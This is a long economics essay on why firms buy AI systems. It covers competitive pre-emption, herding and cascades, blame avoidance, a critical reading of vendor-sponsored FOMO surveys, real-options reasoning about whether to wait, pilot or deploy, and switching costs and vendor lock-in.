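Economists use the term "pre-emption" for racing to adopt a technology before a rival does. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole set out the classic model in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). Two firms can adopt a technology whose cost falls over time, and whichever goes first earns more until the other catches up. Both would like to wait for a lower cost, but neither wants to let the other go first. So one adopts early, at the point where going first is worth no more than going second.

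Suppose two insurers are each considering an AI claims system that costs $1 million. If only one buys it, that insurer gains $2.5 million from faster claims, before the cost of the system, and the other loses $2 million. If both buy it, neither wins customers from the other, and each saves $400,000 in staff costs. The table shows how one insurer's profit changes compared with what it would be if neither bought the system.

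| | The rival buys | The rival does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer buys | −$0.6 million | +$1.5 million |
| The insurer does not buy | −$2 million | 0 |

Each insurer does better by buying, whatever the other does, so both buy and each ends up $600,000 worse off than if neither had. A finance director who compares this year's profit with last year's will calculate an ROI of −60 percent. But if only its rival had bought the system, the insurer would have lost $2 million, so the true benefit is $2.4 million and the ROI is 140 percent. Poor returns in the accounts therefore don't prove that the purchase was a mistake or that the fear behind it was irrational.

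Getting ahead of competitors is a strong reason to hurry only if the early adopter gains something that others can't easily win back, such as customers on long contracts. A chatbot subscription hardly qualifies, because competitors can buy the same one. Sixty-one percent of the chief executives surveyed for IBM's *5 mindshifts to supercharge business growth* in early 2025 said competitive advantage depends on who has the most advanced generative AI. Investors are more doubtful. *Building investor confidence in AI strategy* describes a 2026 survey of more than 500 institutional investors by the consulting firm BCG. Only 22 percent saw AI as a source of lasting advantage, while 39 percent expected all companies to benefit from the efficiency gains and 27 percent expected early adopters' lead to fade.

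### Copying what others buy

Firms may also copy competitors because they think those competitors know something they don't. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Abhijit Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, 1992) showed how this can lead sensible people to ignore their own evidence. In an information cascade, each buyer sees what earlier buyers did but not the evidence they had.

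Suppose an AI system costs $100,000 and is equally likely to bring every firm in an industry $200,000 or nothing. Each firm runs a pilot, which gives the right answer two times out of three, and keeps the result private. The firms then decide one after another whether to buy. A firm buys if it thinks the system is more likely than not to work, and follows its own pilot if the evidence is balanced.

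Firm A's pilot goes well, so it buys the system, and firm B then does the same after its own good pilot. Firm C's pilot goes badly. On that evidence alone, the system has a one in three chance of working, and firm C would expect to lose about $33,000 by buying it. But firm C can work out that A and B both had good pilots. Its own bad result cancels one of theirs, which leaves one good result and a two in three chance of success. Firm C now expects to gain about $33,000, so it buys despite its own bad pilot.

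Firm D learns nothing from C's purchase, because C would have bought regardless of its pilot's result. D is therefore in the same position as C and also buys, as does every firm after it. A hundred purchases then reflect the evidence of only two pilots. If the system is worthless, there is a one in nine chance that the first two pilots both wrongly suggest that it works and the whole industry buys it.

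Copying is still rational for firm C, because in this example firms in a cascade settle on the wrong choice one time in five, while a firm that trusts only its own pilot is wrong one time in three. But if all hundred firms shared their pilot results, they would almost never be wrong. Firm C would do better to ask A and B how their pilots went, and how the system has worked since, than to count purchases. It also has less reason to copy them if its work differs from theirs, because a system that reads invoices well may be useless for legal contracts.

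Cascades can also end suddenly, even when the technology hasn't changed. Suppose a trade journal reports one failed pilot that is as reliable as the firms' own. The next firm with a bad pilot then has two good results and two bad ones to consider, so it follows its own result instead of buying automatically.

### Avoiding blame and putting on a show

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) why managers may copy one another to protect their reputations. In their model, good managers tend to receive similar information and bad managers don't. A manager therefore looks less competent after making a mistake alone than after making the same mistake as everyone else, which can be put down to bad luck.

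Suppose a chief information officer thinks the $100,000 system has a 40 percent chance of working, so her firm would expect to lose $20,000 by buying it. The board will blame the technology if she buys it and it fails at every firm, but it will blame her if she refuses and it works for every competitor. Buying may therefore be rational for her even though it is a bad decision for the firm.

Chief executives have some reason to think this way. Roughly half believe their job security will ultimately depend on getting AI right, according to the BCG article *AI Isn't Keeping CEOs Up at Night* (Michelman, 2026). But if boards take that to mean earning a return on AI, buying a system that fails offers a chief executive little protection, unless the board accepts that competitors' systems failed too.

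A firm may also buy AI to be seen doing so. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains that an action can reveal a hidden quality if people who lack that quality would find the action too difficult or expensive. A bank that announces the purchase of 10,000 chatbot seats therefore reveals very little about how well it is run, because a badly run bank could buy them just as easily. A published fall in the bank's cost per loan application would be more convincing.

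Buying for show can still benefit shareholders if investors don't look closely. If a company worth $1 billion spends $240,000 on 1,000 seats and its shares rise by 0.1 percent, shareholders gain $1 million on paper, at least until investors ask about results. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) describes more deceptive versions, such as adding a basic ready-made model that changes nothing so the company can advertise its use of AI. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how common this is.

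### What the surveys asked

Four recent surveys help show how many firms buy out of fear, but their sponsors all sell to worried firms. IBM, which sells AI and consulting, surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025 (IBM, 2025). *Human-first, machine enhanced* (2026), from the workforce-planning software company Orgvue, covers 1,163 senior decision-makers at organisations with more than 500 employees. For *AI Investment Boom Fuelled More by Fear of Missing Out* (2026), the research firm IDC surveyed 800 technology leaders on behalf of Expereo, which sells network services. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) covers 351 chief executives and 274 board members of companies with at least $100 million in revenue.

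| Survey | What respondents said | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | The risk of falling behind "drives them to invest in some technologies" before they clearly understand the value | 64 |
| BCG | "My board is rushing AI transformation" (chief executives only) | 61 |
| Orgvue | They deployed AI "because their competitors had" | 57 |
| Expereo | They are "investing aggressively in AI with little evaluation", driven by fear of being left behind | 20 |

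In IBM's survey, 64 percent of chief executives said that fear of missing out drives some of their technology purchases, but the question was about technology in general, not AI. *Most AI Spending Is Driven by FOMO* (Mousicos, 2025), a Tech.co article, applies the figure to AI, and its headline treats a share of chief executives as a share of spending. If 64 of 100 chief executives with equal technology budgets each spent 5 percent of their budget this way, these purchases would make up about 3 percent of total spending. In the same survey, only 37 percent said it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" with new technology, and 65 percent said their organisations favour AI uses based on ROI. At least 29 percent must therefore have reported both buying some technology out of fear and favouring AI uses based on ROI.

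Orgvue says in one place that 57 percent of leaders deployed AI because their competitors had, and in another that this was their main reason. IT Brief UK reports that the same 57 percent also said projects had stalled or failed because of rushed deployment, so Orgvue may have combined two claims in one question. When Orgvue asked directly about fears, only 23 percent feared that their organisation would be left behind if it didn't understand AI better, while 28 percent feared wasting money on the wrong product.

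The survey for Expereo comes closest to measuring fear of missing out as a reason to buy AI, but its wording combines fear with aggressive spending and little evaluation, so it doesn't fit a firm that is afraid but careful. Expereo also reports that around 70 percent invest because of AI's potential or because they fear falling behind. This figure is weak evidence of fear because it includes firms motivated by AI's potential, which is a good reason to invest. Enterprise Times' *Is FOMO driving AI investment* (2026), a review of the full IDC document, found the data on how firms evaluate AI unclear. Expereo's headline contrasts fear with actual results, but in its *Enterprise Horizons 2026*, about 60 percent of respondents reported a positive ROI.

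The answers varied by region. Thirty-seven percent of organisations in Asia-Pacific said they were investing aggressively out of fear, compared with 13 percent in Europe and 10 percent in the United States. Yet the United States had the highest adoption of the four countries that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, so fear is probably not the main reason for its lead.

### Pressure from boards and investors

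BCG's question about boards doesn't mention fear, and a board may be in a hurry because it has good reason to think AI will be profitable. BCG's evidence for what it calls "board FOMO" is that directors who are unsure of their own AI knowledge are more likely to think their company is moving too slowly. But only 2 percent of the 274 directors, about five people, said they were unsure. Of these, 40 percent thought the pace too slow, 40 percent thought it inconsistent and 20 percent thought it right, which matches two, two and one out of five, so the link seems to rest on two directors. In its press release, BCG wrote more cautiously that fear of missing out "may be contributing" to boards' haste.

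Managers may buy AI simply because their boss tells them to. In IBM's (2026) survey of 2,000 technology executives, 80 percent reported an AI mandate from their chief executive, but only 11 percent felt fully ready for the number of agents they expected to deploy within the next year.

Chief executives seem to face less pressure to show results. Only about a quarter reported high or very high pressure to deliver profit from AI within six months, and Michelman ranks getting value from AI ninth out of 11 sources of stress. Strong pressure to adopt AI combined with weak pressure to deliver results would encourage buying it for show. But chief executives in the BCG survey of boards estimated that 35 percent of their performance evaluation depends on meeting goals for AI's return, while directors put it at 27 percent. If either estimate is roughly right, a chief executive who buys AI to impress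 the board could get a worse evaluation the next year if it misses those goals.

Investors also want quick returns. The advisory firm Teneo surveyed more than 350 chief executives of large public companies and 400 institutional investors in October and November 2025. Teneo's *Scaling AI for Success* reports that 53 percent of the investors expected new AI projects to pay off within six months, compared with 16 percent of chief executives at companies with at least $10 billion in revenue.

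Sixty-eight percent of the chief executives Teneo surveyed planned to spend more on AI in 2026, although fewer than half of their current projects had a positive return. Fear of missing out could explain these plans, but so could the expectation that, as with pilots, a few successful projects will pay for the rest. The figures cover spending and returns rather than motives, so they don't show which explanation is right.

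A firm that buys AI to please investors may also misjudge what they want. In BCG's investor survey, 77 percent deliberately evaluated companies' AI strategies, but 37 percent considered current AI investment too aggressive, compared with 22 percent who considered it too conservative.

### The motives executives report

Executives mostly give ordinary business reasons for buying AI. In the CFO Survey, finance chiefs rated nine motives from 0 (not a reason) to 4 (extremely important). Production efficiency came first with an average of 2.9, followed by better decisions and labour productivity at 2.7 each. Reaching customers scored 2.4, better products 2.3 and cutting labour costs 2.0. Upgrading physical capital came last at 1.7.

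None of the nine motives is about competitors, so the ratings can't show that fear is rare, only that executives think they have other good reasons. Baslandze and colleagues also found that gains in revenue per worker were most closely associated with two motives, improving products and reaching customers. This suggests that the stated motives are more than excuses, though the same executives reported both the motives and the gains.

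People may under-report fear for several reasons. A manager who bought AI to avoid blame would defeat the purpose by admitting it. Firm C in the cascade would sincerely say that it bought the system because it expected to profit, even though its own pilot went badly. And a manager whose purchase worked well may remember it as good judgement.

Vendors' surveys may over-report fear of missing out, because people tend to agree with survey statements and because vendors that sell fixes for hasty AI projects benefit from finding many of them. The chief executive of Expereo, which sells network services, says network problems usually cause the gap between AI ambition and outcomes, while Orgvue, which sells workforce design software, blames poor workforce design.

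A list experiment could avoid some of these problems, since no firm would have to admit to following its competitors. Researchers would show half the firms four ordinary motives and ask only how many apply. The other half would see the same four plus "our competitors were doing it". If the first group averaged 2.1 motives and the second 2.4, about 30 percent of firms bought partly because of their competitors.

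Fear of missing out may also be fading. In the Gartner note from March 2026, Rice wrote that clients were pausing new AI ideas to get results from their current projects first. This is one analyst's impression, not a survey, but Gartner talks to many firms that buy technology. It is compatible with rising AI budgets, since a firm can pause new projects and still spend more on the ones it has.

### Whether firms copy one another

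In a trial, Ferrando and colleagues told euro-area firms about their competitors' AI investment, and the firms' planned investment rose. This is better evidence than any of these surveys that competitors influence AI spending. But pre-emption, herding and blame avoidance explain the rise equally well, and the firms reported plans rather than purchases.

*Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies* (Dahlke, Beck and colleagues, 2024) studied actual AI adoption using the websites of firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and the links between them. Firms close to sources of AI knowledge, whether through location, industry or direct links, were more likely to use AI. They may have learned from their contacts, but firms with links to AI experts probably also differ from others in ways that make AI more useful to them.

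A study of farmers suggests a better way to tell learning from fear of missing out. *Learning about a New Technology* (Conley and Udry, 2010) found that pineapple growers in Ghana changed their use of fertiliser to match neighbours who had done surprisingly well. A firm is probably learning from its competitors if it copies only those whose AI has worked, and is more likely afraid of being left out if it buys after every competitor's announcement, whatever the results.

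### What the fear does to adoption

Fear of missing out probably leads more firms to buy AI but lowers average use among buyers. Suppose 40 firms of equal size would buy AI anyway, and half of their staff use it every week. Another 20 firms of the same size buy it out of fear, and only a tenth of their staff use it every week. The average among buyers falls from 50 to 37 percent, even though more people use AI than before and nobody uses it less.

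Fear of missing out probably has a modest effect on AI purchases. If the survey for Expereo is roughly right, about one in five large organisations spends aggressively out of fear, and some of those would have bought AI anyway. These surveys cover few small firms, but about a third of American employers have no plans to use AI and say it doesn't apply to them, so the fear can't be widespread among small businesses.

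Fear of missing out can lead to extensive use of AI as well as shallow use, because a firm that expects to lose customers to a faster rival has a strong reason to make its system work. In a survey for Expereo, 35 percent of organisations in Asia-Pacific, where fear was most common, reported extensive use of AI, compared with 25 percent across the whole survey. Regions differ in many other ways, but if fear mainly led firms to buy licenses they didn't use, extensive use would more likely be below average in Asia-Pacific.

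Investing in haste can still do damage. Half of the chief executives IBM surveyed said the pace of recent investment had left them with disconnected technology. According to Gartner (2025), AI's weak business value often results from executives' urgency rather than workers' resistance. In Gartner's July 2025 survey of 2,986 employees, 37 percent said they could use AI but didn't because their co-workers weren't using it. Copying can therefore increase AI purchases across an industry while limiting its use within each firm.

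Firms often cut AI projects later, but these cuts are harder to blame on fear of missing out. In a 2026 IDC survey of 673 organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 59 percent had ended, cut back or missed an AI project in the previous two years. The most common cause was poor data quality or integration, at 38 percent. A firm that buys in a hurry is more likely to discover such problems late, but careful firms also stop projects, and the survey doesn't compare the two.

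How soon firms cut AI spending should depend on why they bought the technology. Firms that bought because others did may all stop once bad results become public. A manager who bought to avoid blame has a reason to keep paying for a disappointing system while competitors keep theirs, because being the only one to cancel is as risky as being the only one not to buy.

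## Whether to wait, test or commit

Fear of missing out can lead a firm to buy AI before it has any evidence of its value. But a firm may be convinced that an AI system would pay for itself and still do better by waiting to install it. Some firms that seem to doubt AI's value may therefore be sensibly waiting for a better time to adopt it.

### The value of waiting

A real option is a firm's right, but not its obligation, to invest later, when it knows more. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) is the standard book on the idea. Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest when the expected benefits, in today's money, exceed the cost. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) showed that this rule can mislead a firm that can postpone an investment but can't undo it, because by investing now it loses the chance to wait for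 more information.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chance. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a firm that builds now can expect sales worth $1,100, a gain of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected gain is $386 in today's money. It should wait, even though building now would be profitable on average. It should build now only if the factory costs less than $642.

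*Invest or Exit?* (2019), a paper on investment timing, lists three conditions under which more uncertainty justifies a longer wait: the firm can't get its money back, it learns more as time passes, and it is free to postpone. An insurer that rebuilds its claims department around AI meets all three. Pindyck found in a model of factory capacity that a firm facing moderate uncertainty should also build much less than it would if it could undo the investment. By the same logic, the insurer might sensibly install AI in one department and leave the others alone for now.

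The decision also depends on what the firm is uncertain about. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992), a project pays $2.80 when finished and starts with a phase that costs $1. There is a 50 percent chance that this phase completes the project, and otherwise the firm needs another phase costing $4. If the firm can stop after the first phase, it should start, even though the expected cost of finishing is $3. It pays $1 for a 50 percent chance of $2.80, an expected gain of $0.40.

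Pindyck then considers an investment that pays $3.20 and costs $3 today, but will cost either $2 or $4 next year. A firm that invests now gains $0.20. If it waits and invests only if the cost falls, its expected gain is $0.60. Uncertainty is a reason to wait here because the firm will learn next year's cost whether or not it invests. When a firm can learn only by starting, uncertainty is instead a reason to start.

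Firms can resolve some uncertainty about AI only by trying it, and some by waiting. A wholesaler can find out whether a model reads its suppliers' handwritten delivery notes only by testing it on some of them, but it will find out how good next year's models are without doing anything.

### Deploying, waiting or running a pilot

Tewari, a venture investor in AI and business software, combines these choices in a model with two dates, called this year and next year in the example below. This year the firm can deploy an AI system fully, wait, or run a pilot. If it waits or runs a pilot, it decides next year whether to deploy, after seeing how much AI has improved.

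The table defines the symbols and gives their values for an invented example, in which a wholesaler is considering an AI system to process its orders. Amounts of money are in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Scale of the use: how much the task matters to the firm | 1 |
| m | Capability of AI this year, including its cost and reliability | 1 |
| M | Capability of AI next year | 1 or 3, with equal chance |
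| k | The firm's own ability to use AI | 1 |
| I | Sunk cost of deploying, which the firm can't recover | 1.5 |
| δ | Discount factor: the value today of $1 next year | 0.9 |
| s | Share of AI's progress that a system installed this year captures | 20% |
| d | Ability the firm gains by deploying | 0 |
| L | Ability the firm gains from a pilot | 0.3 |
| p | Cost of a pilot | 0.1 |

The values of the three choices are:

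Deploy = A × k × m − I + δ × A × (k + d) × [m + s × (average M − m)]

Wait = δ × average of [A × k × M − I, or zero if that is negative]

Pilot = −p + δ × average of [A × (k + L) × M − I, or zero if that is negative]

If the wholesaler deploys now, it pays $1.5 million and earns $1 million this year. AI's capability will on average rise from 1 to 2 by next year, but the installed system captures only a fifth of the improvement, so it earns an average of $1.2 million that year, which is worth $1.08 million today. Deploying now is therefore worth $580,000 after its cost.

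If the wholesaler waits and AI doesn't improve, deploying next year would cost $1.5 million and earn only $1 million, so it doesn't deploy. If capability rises to 3, it pays $1.5 million and earns $3 million, for a net gain of $1.5 million. After allowing for the 50 percent chance of that gain and the discount, waiting is worth $675,000.

A pilot costs $100,000 and raises the wholesaler's ability to 1.3. If AI doesn't improve, deploying next year would earn only $1.3 million, so the wholesaler would stop after the pilot. If capability rises to 3, deploying would earn $3.9 million, a net gain of $2.4 million. That gain is worth $1.08 million today after allowing for the odds. Subtracting the cost of the pilot leaves $980,000.

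The wholesaler should run the pilot, although it would also make money by deploying now. Half of such pilots would not lead to deployment even if every firm decided correctly. So the fact that only about a third of pilots seem to lead to deployment at large firms does not by itself show that these firms choose or run their pilots badly.

### How faster progress can delay deployment

Whether to deploy or pilot depends heavily on how much of AI's progress an installed system can capture. If it captures more than about 64 percent, the wholesaler should deploy now. A firm might raise this share by designing the system so that the AI model can be replaced without rebuilding the rest. Uncertainty may then even become a reason to start. *Invest or Exit?* describes a model by Alvarez and Stenbacka (2001) in which greater market uncertainty raises the value of adopting a technology that the firm can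 improve later.

The next table changes only AI's capability next year. The values of the choices are again in millions of dollars.

| AI's capability next year | Deploy | Wait | Pilot | Share captured above which deploying is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 0.40 | 0 | −0.10 | Any |
| 1 or 2 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.40 | Any |
| 1 or 3 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 64% |
| 1 or 4 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 1.57 | 86% |
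| 2 for certain | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 54% |

The wholesaler would deploy AI at once if it knew that AI would never improve, or if capability could at best double. If capability might triple, it should run a pilot instead, because deploying now would tie it to a system that misses most of the improvement. Tewari calls this the AI waiting paradox. Better prospects for AI make waiting, running a pilot and deploying now all more valuable, but they add the least to the value of deploying now.

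When deployment teaches the firm nothing, the paradox arises if the chance that the firm will deploy next year is greater than the share of progress an installed system captures. A small improvement in next year's AI then adds more to the value of waiting than to the value of deploying now. In the example, the chance is 50 percent and the share is 20 percent.

Uncertainty about future capability can make waiting more valuable, even when the average outcome is the same. Waiting would be worth less than deploying if capability were certain to reach 2, but worth more if it had an even chance of reaching 1 or 3, because the wholesaler could take advantage of a good outcome and avoid a bad one. Uncertainty also makes the pilot more valuable. So a firm that responds sensibly to fast, unpredictable progress may start more experiments while installing fewer permanent systems, and it would look hesitant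 in a survey that counts only systems in production.

### What the model leaves out

Tewari's numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and his firm may hold investments that benefit if companies follow his advice. The claim that a pilot can be the best choice nearly follows from the model's assumptions, because if a pilot can teach a firm an unlimited amount at a fixed cost, some amount of learning must make it the best choice. Evidence is needed to establish whether real pilots teach that much.

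In the example, the wholesaler's pilot is worth more than waiting if it raises the firm's ability by more than about 7 percent, which isn't a very high bar. At the assumed 30 percent, it would be worth running even if it cost up to $405,000. If it teaches nothing, it is worth $575,000, slightly less than deploying now and $100,000 less than waiting. That can easily happen with a polished demonstration, or with a pilot in which employees learn the quirks of a model that the supplier replaces six months later. Learning how to access the order data legally, or which orders need a person's judgement, is more likely to remain useful. Many firms don't measure what their pilots achieve, so it's doubtful that they learn much from them.

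The assumption that deployment teaches nothing also favours the pilot. People often learn more from running a system with real customers than from a trial. If deploying raised the wholesaler's ability by the same 30 percent, it would be worth $904,000, close to the value of the pilot. If it raised ability by more than about 37 percent, deploying would be the best choice.

Competitors can make delay expensive, so Tewari subtracts the cost of delay from the value of waiting and the value of a pilot. If the wholesaler would lose $200,000 of business by running a pilot instead of deploying, and at least as much by waiting, the share of progress that justifies deploying falls from 64 to 42 percent. If delay cost it more than $400,000, it should deploy at once. This cost probably varies a great deal. Customers may leave a wholesaler whose competitor delivers a day sooner, but few would notice that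 a competitor processes its invoices more cheaply.

Including rivals this way leaves out how they respond to one another. A competitor can also make waiting more attractive, because the wholesaler can watch how the competitor's system performs and avoid the same mistakes.

The model also ends after the second date, so the firm has no reason to wait any longer. In reality, a better AI model will probably be on the way next year too, and the wholesaler could use the same argument to put off deployment again, losing another year of benefits each time.

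Tewari therefore adds a version in which AI keeps changing and the firm can deploy at any time, though it leaves out pilots. The firm should deploy once the system's expected benefits reach a certain multiple of its cost. He assumes a discount rate of 10 percent and average progress of 2.5 percent a year. The multiple is then 1.3 if progress is certain, 1.9 if the yearly rate of progress has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and 2.9 if the standard deviation is 40 points.

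These figures shouldn't be taken as advice for buying AI, because 2.5 percent a year is very slow. The formula works only if the benefits grow more slowly than the discount rate. If they grew faster forever, the firm would always do better by waiting another year and would never deploy. Nobody expects such growth to last forever, but while it lasts, a firm can't use the formula to decide when to stop waiting.

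### Evidence that uncertainty delays investment

The most relevant study is *Awaiting the prompt?* by Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues (2026). According to Tewari, it found that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment after ChatGPT came out. Its explanation is that these firms were waiting because they didn't yet know how AI would affect them.

Four of its five authors also wrote *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of corporate bonds, so the two designs are probably similar. The bond study compared American companies with more and less exposed workforces in the two years before and after ChatGPT's release. This method, called difference-in-differences, attributes a new gap between the groups to the release if they had been moving in parallel before it.

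For each standard deviation of exposure, a company's monthly share returns were 0.55 percentage points higher, but the extra interest it paid over government bonds also rose by nearly 0.08 percentage points. Option prices implied larger future swings in the exposed companies' share prices, and analysts disagreed more about their earnings. Gandhi and colleagues argue that AI gave these companies a chance to reorganise their workforces, but with the cost and the odds of success unknown. Shareholders gain from the larger possible profits, while lenders mainly bear more risk of default.

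Several checks support this result. The groups' borrowing costs had moved in parallel before the release, and testing a false release date a year earlier showed almost no effect. Comparing companies within the same industry in the same month still showed an effect of a little over 0.07 percentage points, so a slump in the technology industry can't explain it. The researchers also report that exposed companies issued less debt after the release, as one would expect if they were investing less.

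This is good evidence that ChatGPT created uncertainty for exposed companies, but weaker evidence that firms delayed adopting AI. Exposure measures how much of a company's work generative AI could do, and some of the most exposed companies may be its heaviest users. In Census data, the information sector has one of the highest rates of AI use. A company can also adopt AI while its investment falls, because accountants usually treat a chatbot subscription as a running cost rather than an investment, and a company that expects to employ fewer people may cancel a new office. The bond study covers very large companies, with median assets of about $59 billion, so its results may not apply to smaller ones.

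Investors reacted as if AI had some value to these companies. The exposure measure comes from *Generative AI and Firm Values*, by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, which found that a portfolio favouring companies with exposed workforces over less exposed ones earned 5 percent in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. If exposed companies then cut investment, it probably wasn't because they believed AI had nothing to offer them. But these returns don't show whether managers were waiting for better AI or for proof that it worked.

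More general research supports the link between uncertainty and delay. In *Uncertainty Shocks, Adjustment Costs, and Firm Beliefs*, Dibiasi, Mikosch and Sarferaz (2025) presented managers from a representative sample of firms with a scenario in which uncertainty rose. The managers expected to invest, employ and produce less in the short and medium term. Because the researchers chose the scenario, the managers' own circumstances can't have caused the rise in uncertainty. However, the scenario wasn't about AI, and the managers reported expectations rather than decisions.

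Reyes (2026) measured uncertainty about AI directly, using a monthly index based on American newspaper coverage. Good or bad news about AI often arrives at the same time as uncertainty, so *The macroeconomic effects of AI uncertainty* (2026) separates the two statistically. A rise in uncertainty lowered share prices, wages and hours worked. Firms that postpone projects may need fewer hours of work, but wages could also fall because employers who may soon automate a job can bargain harder. The results are therefore consistent with firms delaying AI purchases, but they don't show that firms did so.

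### How to tell waiting from unproven value

A firm that wants proof of value and a firm waiting for better AI should react differently to news, as the table shows.

| News | A firm that wants proof of value | A firm waiting for better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Its own pilot brings a clear gain | Deploys | May still wait |
| Similar firms publish good, well-measured returns | Becomes more likely to deploy | Changes little |
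| A supplier announces a much better model for next year | Changes little | Waits longer |
| A supplier promises to move the system to new models for free | Changes little | Becomes more likely to deploy |

The promise of free upgrades is an especially informative test because it lets the installed system capture a larger share of future progress without giving the firm any evidence of the system's value today. A money-back guarantee would be less useful because it would reassure both firms.

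Surveys could also ask firms that have held back whether they would deploy today's AI if they knew it would never improve. The wholesaler in the example would say yes. A firm that doubts whether AI works would say no or that it still didn't know. None of the surveys of non-users offered an answer like this. The closest, that the technology is "not mature enough", could mean either that the firm is waiting for better AI or that it doubts today's AI works.

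Other survey results are consistent with firms choosing to wait, but do not prove it. Most firms in the CFO Survey that had spent nothing on AI were postponing it rather than rejecting it. The move towards shorter technology contracts lets firms change their minds sooner, but a firm that is simply unsure whether AI works would also want a short contract.

Rational waiting explains well why some firms run pilots but put off expensive systems that they would have to rebuild when a better model arrives. It is much less convincing when a firm doesn't use even a chatbot. A chatbot subscription costs little per user, and the supplier updates the models, so the firm gets most of the progress without paying to install anything again. If a firm like this has suitable work, it gains almost nothing by waiting.

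A firm that mainly doubts whether AI can do the work it needs done has little reason to delay a pilot, because it won't find out from next year's announcements. A large insurer in this position should usually test a system now, but for a three-person firm, a proper test may cost more than the system could ever save.

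## Switching costs and dependence on a vendor

A firm that commits to an AI system may find it hard to switch suppliers later. This could discourage firms from buying AI, or it could let suppliers keep more of the gains AI brings to the firms that buy it. The evidence points mostly to the second effect, although nobody has measured the first directly.

### What a firm has to redo

A switching cost is anything a customer must spend or lose to change suppliers. Vendor lock-in means staying with a supplier that the customer would leave if there were no switching costs. A customer that is satisfied with its supplier can therefore have high switching costs without being locked in.

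| What the firm has built up | What it must do when it changes supplier |
|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Rewrite instructions that suited the old model and check the new model's answers |
| Fine-tuned models | Train the new supplier's model on the firm's examples |
| Connectors and permissions | Reconnect the AI to the firm's software and decide again what it may read or change |
| Stored history | Export past conversations, or lose them |
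| Staff habits | Teach people the new product and put up with slower work for a while |
| Security review | Examine the new supplier's safeguards |
| Contracts | Negotiate price, liability and the use of data, and perhaps pay off the old contract |

In 2024 most large firms designed their applications so that they could easily swap one model for another, but Wang and colleagues found in their 2025 survey that agents had made this harder. One technology leader told them that "all the prompts have been tuned for OpenAI" and that an agent's instructions run to many pages. An agent's steps also depend on one another. If a new model words the result of step two differently, step five may fail, so the firm has to test the whole sequence again.

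Fine-tuning means training a model further on the firm's own examples. It is expensive, and the firm usually can't take the tuned model to another supplier. Fewer firms now need fine-tuning, because newer models often do nearly as well when given the examples in a long prompt.

Some of these costs arise even when a firm adds a supplier without replacing the old one. Costa points out that for each additional AI company, the firm needs a separate security review and an agreement on how long the company keeps data, where it stores the data and whether it may train on the data.

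The total cost of switching vendors depends mostly on how deeply the firm uses AI. An office that uses a chatbot to draft emails could switch in an afternoon, while an insurer whose AI agent works in six internal systems might need most of a year.

### Model, cloud and office software

A firm can depend on the company that develops an AI model, the cloud company that runs it or the office software that contains it. The model is usually the easiest to replace. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) describes changing models as far less trouble than changing the software that holds a firm's customer, accounting or staff records.

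Many firms buy models through the cloud company that already stores their data, which can save them from signing a new contract. If the cloud company offers several developers' models, the firm can change models easily but still depends on the cloud company. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, report that about 80 percent of large firms are comfortable getting models directly from the developer, up from about 40 percent in March 2024.

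Customers probably find it harder to switch away from office software. Microsoft 365 Copilot was the leading chatbot among the large firms in the same survey, and 65 percent preferred established software companies' AI products when these were available, citing trust, integration with their systems and simple purchasing. These are real benefits, so the preference doesn't prove lock-in, but some customers may not know how the alternatives compare. In an earlier survey, software developers' willingness to recommend Microsoft's Copilot fell by 48 points after they tried a competitor, Cursor.

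A firm can keep its office software while the AI model inside it changes. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) reports that Microsoft began to rely on several developers' models in March 2026. How often firms change models is therefore a poor measure of how dependent they are on Microsoft.

### When switching pays

A firm should switch if:

(yearly saving + yearly value of better quality) × years they last > switching cost

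A hypothetical retailer spends $2 million a year with one AI supplier. A rival offers the same quality for 20 percent less, which would save $400,000 a year. Migration would cost $500,000, which the retailer would recover in 15 months. If the price difference lasted two years, the retailer would end up $300,000 ahead. But if the old supplier matched the rival's price after six months, the retailer would have saved only $200,000, leaving it $300,000 behind. New models appear every few months, so a buyer can rarely count on a price difference lasting two years.

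Extra failures can also offset the saving from a lower price, PitchBook (2026) warns. If the rival's model failed 10,000 more times a year for the retailer, and each failure took $10 of staff time to fix, the saving would fall to $300,000 a year and the payback period would rise to 20 months.

The old supplier can keep the retailer without matching the rival's price. If the retailer expects the price difference to last two years, a discount of $150,000 a year makes staying cost the same as switching. The supplier can then charge $1.85 million a year for a service that the rival sells for $1.6 million. The extra $250,000 a year is the switching cost spread over two years.

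New work doesn't have to be migrated. If the retailer starts another project of the same size, it can give that project to the rival and save $400,000 a year. It has to pay for another security review and contract, but it gains the option to move more work later. A firm whose use of AI is growing quickly can therefore shift most of its spending to a new supplier within a few years without moving any existing work.

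### Low prices now, higher prices later

Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro's *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (1988) and Paul Klemperer's *Competition When Consumers Have Switching Costs* (1995) are two standard works on how suppliers treat customers who can't easily leave. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, sum up the pattern as "invest then harvest", meaning that a supplier charges little to win customers and raises its price once leaving would be expensive for them.

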